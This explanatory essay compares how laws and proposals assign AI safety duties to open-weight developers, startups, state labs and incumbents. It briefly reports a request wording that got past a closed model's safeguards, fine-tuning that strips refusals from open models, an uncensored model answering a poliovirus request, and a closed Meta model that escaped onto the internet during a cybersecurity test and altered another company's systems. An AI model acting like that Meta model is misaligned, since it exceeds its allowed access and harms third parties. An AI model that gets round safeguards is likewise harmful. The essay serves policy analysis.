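# Should AI safety obligations differ for open-weight developers, startups, state labs and incumbents?

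## Four kinds of developer and the duties in dispute

AI safety obligations are developers' duties, under laws, contracts and public commitments, to keep their AI models from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The organizations that might owe these duties differ widely. Some are among the richest companies in the world and keep their models on their own servers. Others publish their models for anyone to download, have hardly any income, or belong to a state. Legislators and developers disagree about whether one set of duties can suit them all.

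Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what developers can do about a flaw found after release. On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model, which users can reach only through services its developer controls. Researchers at Amazon found a way of wording requests that got past its safeguards, and the model pointed out software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company had no quick way to check nationalities, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), staff then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that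 screens requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Anthropic disputes that the flaw was dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and the company thought a recall was unjustified. Still, a recall was possible and took hours.

Microsoft had no such option with VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model. The company published it on August 25, 2025, and removed the code eleven days later after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent"; Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) doesn't describe the misuse. Someone had copied the largest version the day before the removal. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a third party's download page, was still offering that copy in 2026, along with the code Microsoft had taken down. In 2024 Microsoft also deleted a language model, WizardLM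 2, a few hours after publishing it, because its researchers had missed a required test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had by then downloaded the model and posted it again.

The two companies' troubles were not equally serious, because a speech model poses little threat to a power grid. But the mechanics would be the same for a model that did pose one. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. The paper has some authority because Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, helped to write it.

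### Weights, fine-tuning and training computation

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The largest models have trillions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run and change the model without asking permission. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers don't release the training data or training code.

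Training starts from more or less arbitrary numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Policymakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and some laws use thresholds of training computation to decide which models they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

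Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Someone else might fine-tune one to stop refusing harmful requests, which takes only a small number of examples, as Tse and colleagues note.

Counting operations is an imperfect way to measure danger, partly because late training can also make a model more dangerous. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3* that this ability grew faster than it expected. A regulator who counted only the computation behind the base model would have seen no difference between the two. A full count would include the later training, but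 there is no reason to think that each extra operation adds the same amount of danger.

### Four labels, three variables

Debates about AI safety obligations usually sort developers into four kinds. Incumbents are large, established companies with high revenue and their own frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights. One example is Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with a model OpenAI had released the previous December. Startups are young firms with little or no revenue, such as Magic, an American company that works on models for writing software. State labs are developers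 that a government owns, directs or mainly funds. Examples include the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the two Swiss federal universities and national supercomputing centre that published the open model Apertus in 2025.

These labels can overlap. "Open-weight" describes how a model is released, "startup" and "incumbent" describe the developer's resources, and "state lab" describes who owns the developer. Every developer can be classified on all three, and many fit two labels at once.

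| Developer | Release | Resources | Ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | closed | large | private investors |
| Amazon | Ergo open, other models closed | very large | private investors |
| Meta | Llama models open | very large | private investors |
| Mistral | Large 4 open | between startup and incumbent | private investors |
| Z.ai | open, sometimes after a delay | smaller than the US incumbents | company with roots in a public university |
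| Magic | closed | small | private investors |
| Shanghai AI Lab | publishes open models | public funding | state-backed |
| Makers of Apertus | open | public funding, modest for this field | public universities and a national computing centre |

Amazon is the clearest case of overlap. It is an incumbent by any measure of size, and on December 1, 2026 it published the weights of Ergo, a model for software work. Amazon (2026) said it was responding to customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it to their own data. Google and OpenAI also have open-weight models, which Amazon sells through its cloud service alongside those of Mistral and the Chinese startup Moonshot, according to eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*. Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed. Release is therefore a property of a model, and "open-weight developer" describes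 a developer only in relation to a particular model. A law that classified whole companies as open or closed would have trouble placing much of the industry.

A developer's control over its model can also change within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave access only to selected security partners. During those two weeks Z.ai had much the same control over its model that Anthropic had over Fable 5, but it had almost none afterwards.

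A developer's resources are a poor guide to how capable its model is. Moonshot, which the press still calls a startup, makes the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi solved 77.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 71.3% for Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5. But Kimi passed only 58.6% of a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company had kept out of training, against 85.3% for Opus. The second result is probably the better guide to practical work. Even so, Moonshot is competing with the largest companies on some tests, though the word "startup" might lead a legislator to picture a tiny firm. Nor is Moonshot poor, whatever its revenue, if it can train a model of that size. Mistral, the French developer of Large 4, is also hard to classify, because it is too well established to be a startup in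 the strict sense but much smaller than Amazon.

Ownership also comes in degrees. Z.ai says it grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University, a public institution, but it sells products commercially. Apertus is publicly funded and run by academics, and a rule written for a secret military laboratory seems unlikely to suit it.

### The duties

Eight duties come up again and again in laws, proposals and developers' own promises:

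- Testing for dangerous capabilities, to find out before release whether a model could help someone to build a weapon or break into a computer network.
- A published safety framework, in which the developer commits itself in advance to what it will do at a given level of capability, and so cannot move the bar after seeing the test results.
- Protection of weights from theft, so that criminals or a foreign intelligence service cannot run the model without its safeguards.
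- Monitoring of use, to notice misuse and cut off the people responsible.
- Incident reporting, to tell authorities about harms that testing failed to predict.
- Outside audit, to have someone with no stake in the release check the developer's claims.
- Whistleblower protection, so that employees who know of a danger can report it without losing their jobs.
- Power to halt or withdraw a model, to stop its training or take it out of use when the safeguards turn out to be too weak.

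Many companies already promise to meet several of these duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group METR, covers the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. All twelve promised measures against misuse of released models and some form of internal or external oversight. Eleven promised to protect their weights. Only nine set out conditions under which they would stop a release, and eight set out conditions for stopping development. The twelve included Magic, a startup, and Meta, which has released open-weight models, but not Mistral, Moonshot or Z.ai. These counts cover written promises and don't measure the staff or effort behind them.

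Each of the three variables makes a different group of duties harder to apply. Release matters most for monitoring and withdrawal, because both depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, but Z.ai cannot do the same for a copy of GLM-5.3 on somebody else's computer. A developer that releases its weights still has reason to protect them from theft until it publishes them, and to protect any model that it decides after testing not to publish.

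Resources matter for duties with high fixed costs, especially testing, auditing and writing frameworks. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. A young firm of twenty people could not do this because it has no other teams to draw on.

Ownership affects the duties that rely on an outsider, such as incident reporting and whistleblowing. Reports and complaints about a private company can go to the government, but when the government owns the laboratory, the recipient may be the developer's own superior, who may also have ordered the work.

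### Level, means and proof

People who say that duties should "differ" can mean three things, and they often shift between them. They may mean that the required level of safety should be lower for some developers, so society would accept more risk from them. They may mean that developers should reach the same level by different means. Or they may mean that developers should have to provide different evidence that they have reached the required level.

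The same two companies show that developers can aim for a similar level of risk by different means. Anthropic described its aim for Fable 5 as risks comparable to those of models already in use. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability in New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Moonshot, introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro, said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Both are standards of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Anthropic put classifiers between the model and its users, while Moonshot removed hacking-related material from its training data and practice environments but kept general programming skills. If a law required every developer to screen requests, Moonshot could not comply once the weights were out. Requiring every developer to remove the data instead would take a useful tool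 away from the security specialists to whom Anthropic gives Mythos 5.

Moonshot's standard is looser than it sounds, though, because the two levels are not quite the same. An open-weight model could match the best closed model at hacking without extending any frontier, and it would give that ability to people whom the closed developer screens out.

A rule can also seem stricter for some developers when it tolerates the same harm from all of them. Tse and colleagues recommend that an open-weight model be considered dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. They reason that safeguards and access controls reduce the risk from a closed model but mostly fail to do so for an open one. The same capability therefore leads to more misuse in an open model, which reaches the same level of harm at a lower capability score.

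The evidence that a model is safe has to match the way its developer keeps it safe. For Fable 5, Anthropic pointed to thousands of hours in which its own staff, the US and British governments and private testers tried to defeat the safeguards. That is sensible evidence for a model that will always run with its safeguards on, but it would show very little about an open-weight model, whose users can remove them. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want testers to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do.

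The argument over startups is often about how they should prove their models are safe, even when the participants talk about what level of safety to require. If a public body tests a small firm's model for free, the firm saves money but still has to meet the same level of safety. If the firm is exempt from testing, nobody knows what level it has reached. A state lab may instead have difficulty with disclosure, because its staff could have excellent evidence that a model is safe but be forbidden to show it to anyone outside their government.

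## How present and proposed laws divide developers

Legislators have mostly sorted AI developers by size, measured by the computation that went into a model, the developer's finances, or both. They seldom mention who owns the developer. They disagree about open weights. The European Union relaxes some of its rules for open models unless the models are powerful, three American states treat open and closed models alike, and the White House has reportedly left open models out of its safety reviews.

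Two computing thresholds recur, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and a rough cost estimate helps show which developers they cover. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, that costs around $140 million. Reaching the lower threshold costs a tenth as much, around $14 million. Newer chips do the work for less, and neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Still, many venture-funded startups could afford a $14 million training run, and far fewer a $140 million one.

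### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Any provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the EU market) must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

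Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to establish in advance, the Act presumes it once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as test results or the number of businesses using it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, this power is one of the main differences between the EU's approach and American bills. The power could matter for a model like GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability jumped through further training of the same base model.

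Open-source models are partly exempt. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare documentation for regulators or downstream firms, but it must still meet the copyright and training-data duties. The exemption does not cover models classed as posing systemic risk, so a powerful open model carries the same duties as a powerful closed one.

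The Commission also reads "open-source" narrowly. Under its 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it forbids commercial use or makes very large users request separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission, so Llama models are open-weight but not open-source for the Act's purposes.

The largest version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token, puts its training computation at about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the European threshold, so its makers get the relief. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The developer of a new model on that scale would owe the full set of duties in Europe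 but none under the state laws described below, whose threshold is 10^26.

Small firms get less from the Act than open-source developers do. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simplified ways and to seek support from the Commission's AI Office. It does not let them accept more risk. The EU counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales could therefore qualify on turnover.

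The 2026 amendments to the Act came from a Commission proposal of November 2025, known as the digital omnibus. The proposal extended privileges for small companies to firms with up to 750 staff, and postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. It also gave the AI Office more power over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. It left the 10^25 presumption and the relief for open-source models unchanged.

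State ownership alone makes no difference under the EU AI Act, since its definition of a provider includes public authorities. Coverage depends on the AI's purpose. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs it, and models made solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act therefore covers a public university that publishes a model for general use, but not a defence ministry that builds one for its own forces.

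### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the template for New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, and for Illinois's SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists these as the three enacted state laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as whoever trained it. A developer falls into the upper tier, "large frontier developer", if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Older descriptions of the New York law give a different test, $100 million spent on computation, which was in the version the legislature passed in June 2025 but was replaced in the final text.

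A frontier developer with annual revenue below $500 million has few duties. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days for an incident report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

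Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their weights. Their transparency reports must cover their risk assessments. New York and Illinois require them to file ownership details with a state agency, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. According to CSIS, California's legislature added a similar audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped one from its bill before the governor signed it. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

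SB 53's section on fines covers only large frontier developers, so the tiers differ in more than their duties. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks California law, but the million-dollar penalty doesn't apply to it.

None of the three laws requires a developer to be able to shut down its models. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. American legislators have thus been less willing to impose this duty on any developer than the other seven that recur in this debate.

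The state laws also do not distinguish between open and closed models. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. California's duty to secure weights covers only unreleased ones, so a developer does not breach it by deliberately releasing them. Openness may still matter indirectly, because a developer that gives its models away has less to sell and is less likely to reach $500 million in revenue, unless, like Meta, it earns its money from something else.

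California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has no size test. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who sponsors federal legislation, points out that the law therefore reaches open-source developers. The scope of SB 53 is still partly unsettled. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California still has to decide which companies should be subject to that law as it applies it.

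### Federal policy without a statute

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. It has an executive order, an unpublished review framework, export controls, and an agreement with six companies.

The order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models. In August the White House showed technology companies a framework for these reviews. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which relies on three anonymous sources, the framework would apply to the top models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempt open-weight models. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details, so outsiders cannot check the wording of the exemption, or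 whether it ends at some level of capability as the European exemption does.

Ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer of closed models that declines a review therefore has reason to fear similar action, even though the review is voluntary. An export order would be of little use against weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

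Six companies signed the agreement in September 2026: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier that year. They made four commitments without dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they added in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments and deadlines are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

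The accord has no threshold and covers only companies that signed it. Amazon did not sign, so the accord does not cover it. If the reports are right, Amazon's open model Ergo also falls outside the review framework. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, although both have published open-weight models.

### The bills in Congress

Of the several proposals before Congress, the two with published size tests draw the line between small and large developers in different places. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft closely follows the state laws, including their 10^26 threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that its definition of a large frontier developer also largely matches theirs, which starts at $500 million in yearly revenue. Large developers would have to publish a safety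 framework and, every six months, hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check their compliance and whether their precautions are adequate. Smaller frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 15 days.

But the draft has a second revenue test that the state laws lack. A company with $50 million or less in gross revenue would not be a frontier developer at all, whatever it had trained. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this exempts well-funded developers that sell nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company of the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The post also observes that hardly any company is in the lower tier, since nearly all are either large or below the threshold altogether. That seems right, because a company that can afford 10^26 operations usually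 has either many customers or investors willing to wait years for a return.

The draft would also have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the three frontier laws most. Under the two provisions together, California's light duties on a startup without revenue would have lapsed, and no federal duties would have replaced them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on state law.

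In July the same sponsors put the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and changed the tests. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The $50 million floor is gone from this tier.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
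- A very large frontier developer has, over the same period, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Only very large developers would face a more demanding assessment, in which licensed assessors check whether their precautions are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it doesn't vary with the size of the firm.

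Counting expenditure only partly answers the objection about rich startups, because the bill also requires a minimum revenue before a company counts as large. A company that had spent $3 billion in three years and taken in $40 million would stay in the bottom tier, while one that had spent the same amount and sold $60 million worth of software would be large. It is hard to see why the second would be more dangerous.

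The bill lets the official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, since it also requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which over time reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If a dangerous model needed only 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

The July text has no exemption for open weights, and a few clauses seem written with them in mind. Releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification" if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The duty to protect weights covers only nonpublic ones. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless that source is itself a foundation model. A developer therefore could not use the exclusion to excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out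 that another open model would have given the same one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, now without Obernolte's name; the SAFE AI Act from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

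The bills' sponsors have talked more about these powers than about which developers would be subject to them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act's outline, refers to "frontier labs" and to companies building "the most powerful AI systems", but gives no figure for computation or revenue. Schiff's December 3 announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, likewise refers to "the most advanced" AI development. Only the FRONTIER Act has published tiers that can be applied to a particular company, and those are the tiers from July.

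The powers would still affect the kinds of developer differently. MONITOR would require a licence before release. The government could later withdraw a closed model's licence, but it could do nothing about an open-weight model after release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before use, including internal use, while the other two bills rely on independent verification organizations. Government testing would probably suit small developers better if it saved them an auditor's fee. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability, which matters mainly to the few companies at the frontier. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three bills but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

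### China

China has no single AI law, and its rules do not vary with company size. Its main rules for model developers, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

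The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The exemption depends on the audience, so state ownership makes no difference. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, is covered when it opens a chatbot to the public but exempt when it builds a model for a ministry. It is less clear whether the Measures cover publishing weights, since a file that people download and run themselves is not obviously a service.

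TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the detailed requirements. Its 2024 requirements for generative AI services dealt mainly with forbidden content, but they also required companies building on another developer's model to use one registered with the authorities. This made businesses partly responsible for the open models they used, an approach largely absent from the American laws. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers open models more directly, warning that flaws in a widely shared model can spread to everything built on it. The framework is guidance that developers are not required to follow.

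### Who falls outside the rules

The table compares how each measure treats size, open weights and public developers. A dash marks a point that the announcements and press reports discussed above do not mention.

| Measure | Status | Size test | Open weights | Public and state developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | in force | presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations; smaller models by designation | fewer duties for open-source models, except at systemic risk | covered; military, national security and pure research excluded |
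| California, New York and Illinois laws | enacted | 10^26 operations; upper tier above $500 million revenue a year | no separate rule | no tier of their own; California does not count lawful federal activity as catastrophic risk |
| US review framework | voluntary, unpublished | top models of US developers | exempt, according to press reports | – |
| September accord | voluntary | none; six named companies | no separate rule | none signed |
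| Great American AI Act | discussion draft | 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue; upper tier defined much as in the state laws | not part of the size tests | not part of the size tests |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | bill | 10^26 operations; upper tiers by revenue and AI spending | releasing weights can trigger a new risk assessment | lawful federal activity not counted as catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | "frontier labs" | – | – |
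| MONITOR Act | bill | "advanced" models | – | – |
| China's Interim Measures | in force | none | unclear whether publishing weights is a service | covered only if they serve the public |

A developer about to publish the weights of a very powerful model would face inconsistent rules. In the EU, it would have to meet every duty in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. In California, its duties would depend on its revenue. Under US federal policy, it could apparently skip the review that its closed competitors undergo.

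Another gap concerns people who modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a provider's responsibilities only after using more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The American definitions apply to whoever did the original 10^26 operations. Someone who makes an open model dangerous this way therefore has no safety duties under these laws, although other laws may well forbid what they do with it.

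State labs are the largest omission, since no measure in the table has a tier for them. California and the FRONTIER Act use gross revenue to decide which developers are "large", but a public laboratory has a budget rather than revenue. Unless a court counted its grants as gross revenue, it could train the world's most capable model without qualifying as large, and would then need no safety framework or audit.

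An American government laboratory might fall outside even the bottom tier. The July FRONTIER Act applies to entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and a national laboratory that trained a frontier model on its own supercomputer for weapons research arguably wouldn't be doing so. Even if the bill covered the laboratory, it would not count the risks of the laboratory's lawful work as catastrophic. That exclusion covers only the US federal government, so on paper the bill is stricter with a foreign state's laboratory than with an American one, though an American regulator would have trouble collecting a fine from either.

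The best counterexample is the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty developers signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks. One of them was the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government that publishes open-weight models.

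## The case for the same duties at the same level of danger

Most of these gaps would close if a developer's duties depended only on how dangerous its model is. Supporters of such a rule argue that an attack that disables a hospital's computers does the same harm even if the attackers' model came from a startup or was free to download. They say a model's danger depends on capability (what it can do) and access (who can get it to do it), and that the developer's revenue and ownership matter only so far as they affect those two things. They conclude that equally dangerous models should carry equal duties. They also warn that if a law exempts some developers, risky work will move to them, and the exemption will do more harm over time than it did at first.

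Access is the difficult part of this argument because open and closed models differ in how much access they give. Supporters often overlook that two releases of one model can have the same capability but pose very different levels of danger, and that the argument is then no reason to treat them alike.

### A professor and two companies

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, applied the argument to the White House review, which reportedly left out open models, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The exemption he criticized may not have lasted. Nine days before his article appeared, officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). By the day of his article, they were preparing to do so, according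 to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

MacCarthy thinks banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but he doesn't think this justifies excusing them from review. He writes that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to "acceptable levels" and that publishing the weights is "a separate business decision". His best example is a pair of Meta models. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting Meta skip tests on the second model that it would have to run on the first. The models are closely related and come from the same developer, so the plan to publish the newer one would be the only basis for a lighter rule.

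Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position on July 27, 2026. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting one, which Amodei denied. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said a ban would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He instead proposed mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developer intended. Amodei suspects that open models are riskier, since nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them, but he wants to settle the question case by case through testing.

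He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia". Startups would benefit only because most of their models are weak. Moonshot would have to submit any sufficiently capable model for testing, even if the press calls the company a startup.

OpenAI's version is harder to interpret. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. He also wrote that the requirements should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". If capability is the test, it is unclear why a laboratory's resources should matter. Perhaps Lehane assumes that only rich laboratories can reach the frontier. But he also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep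 getting closer to today's frontier, and some of their developers may not be rich. A rule for well-resourced laboratories might miss those developers even when their models became dangerous enough for a capability rule to cover them.

Both companies already test their models, so a legal duty to do so would cost them little and might cost a rival much more. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, writes that a company asking for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind. That is a reason to examine closely where they would set the threshold and who would run the tests, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

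### Where exemptions send the risk

The point about incentives is much older than the dispute over AI. In 1998 Richard Pierce, an American law professor, opposed special regulatory treatment of small firms in an article called "Small Is Not Beautiful". Shapiro and Goodwin (2013) summarize it sympathetically in *Distorting the Interests of Small Business*. Pierce called such treatment potentially "socially destructive" because small firms cause more than their share of pollution, workplace danger and racial discrimination. He argued that they also have weaker reasons to improve without a regulator. Few people have heard of them, so a scandal does them little harm, and they have too little money to be worth suing. Large firms can also pay exempt firms to do their most harmful work.

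Some of these reasons apply to AI better than others. An obscure developer has less of a reputation to lose than Google does. The threat of lawsuits separates small developers from large ones less clearly, because even the largest company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Pierce reasoned that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs. In *Does Size Matter*, Bradford (2004) makes the good counterargument that the same rule might be even better with an exemption. In his simplest model, regulating an activity of size *s* costs *F + as*, where *F* is a fixed cost, and brings benefits of *bs*. The costs exceed the benefits when *s* is below *F/(b − a)*, so the law should exempt those cases. If Pierce is right that small firms do disproportionate harm, the benefits no longer rise in proportion to size. But they still shrink towards zero as *s* does, while *F* stays the same, so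 it is still better to exempt activities below some size.

However, *s* is the size of the regulated activity, and the right measure varies by law. Bradford suggests the number of employees for wage laws and a factory's output for pollution rules. For AI safety, the natural measure is how much harm the model could do, and by that measure a twenty-person firm with a frontier model is as large as Google. Bradford's reasoning therefore supports exempting weak models, which Amodei and Lehane also want, but gives little support for exempting a small firm with a dangerous model.

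Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models how firms respond to an exemption, including those that cut their output to qualify. He finds that exempting no firms can be best, however expensive compliance is, because the expense also discourages harmful production. But raising an exemption has an ambiguous effect in his model, because a firm that shrinks to escape regulation does more harm per unit but makes fewer units. Lower output probably offsets less of the harm in AI, since a developer that stays small to avoid regulation doesn't thereby limit the harm from a model that anyone can copy.

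An exemption for open weights would give a developer that expected its model to fail a review a reason to publish the weights, the one form of release that nobody can undo. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a milder worry, that leaving open models out of the White House review could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Few developers would probably give away an expensive model just to avoid a voluntary review of up to 30 days. A mandatory test that could block a release would give them a stronger reason to do so, especially if they make their money from something other than selling access to models.

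### If users can remove the safeguards

Many people think testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit. Yoon used a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had already been removed, and it answered when he said he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus.

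MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs (distillation). This is true but not very persuasive. Customers normally fine-tune a closed model on its developer's servers, where the developer can inspect their training examples and cut off their access. Distillation takes much more work than downloading an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

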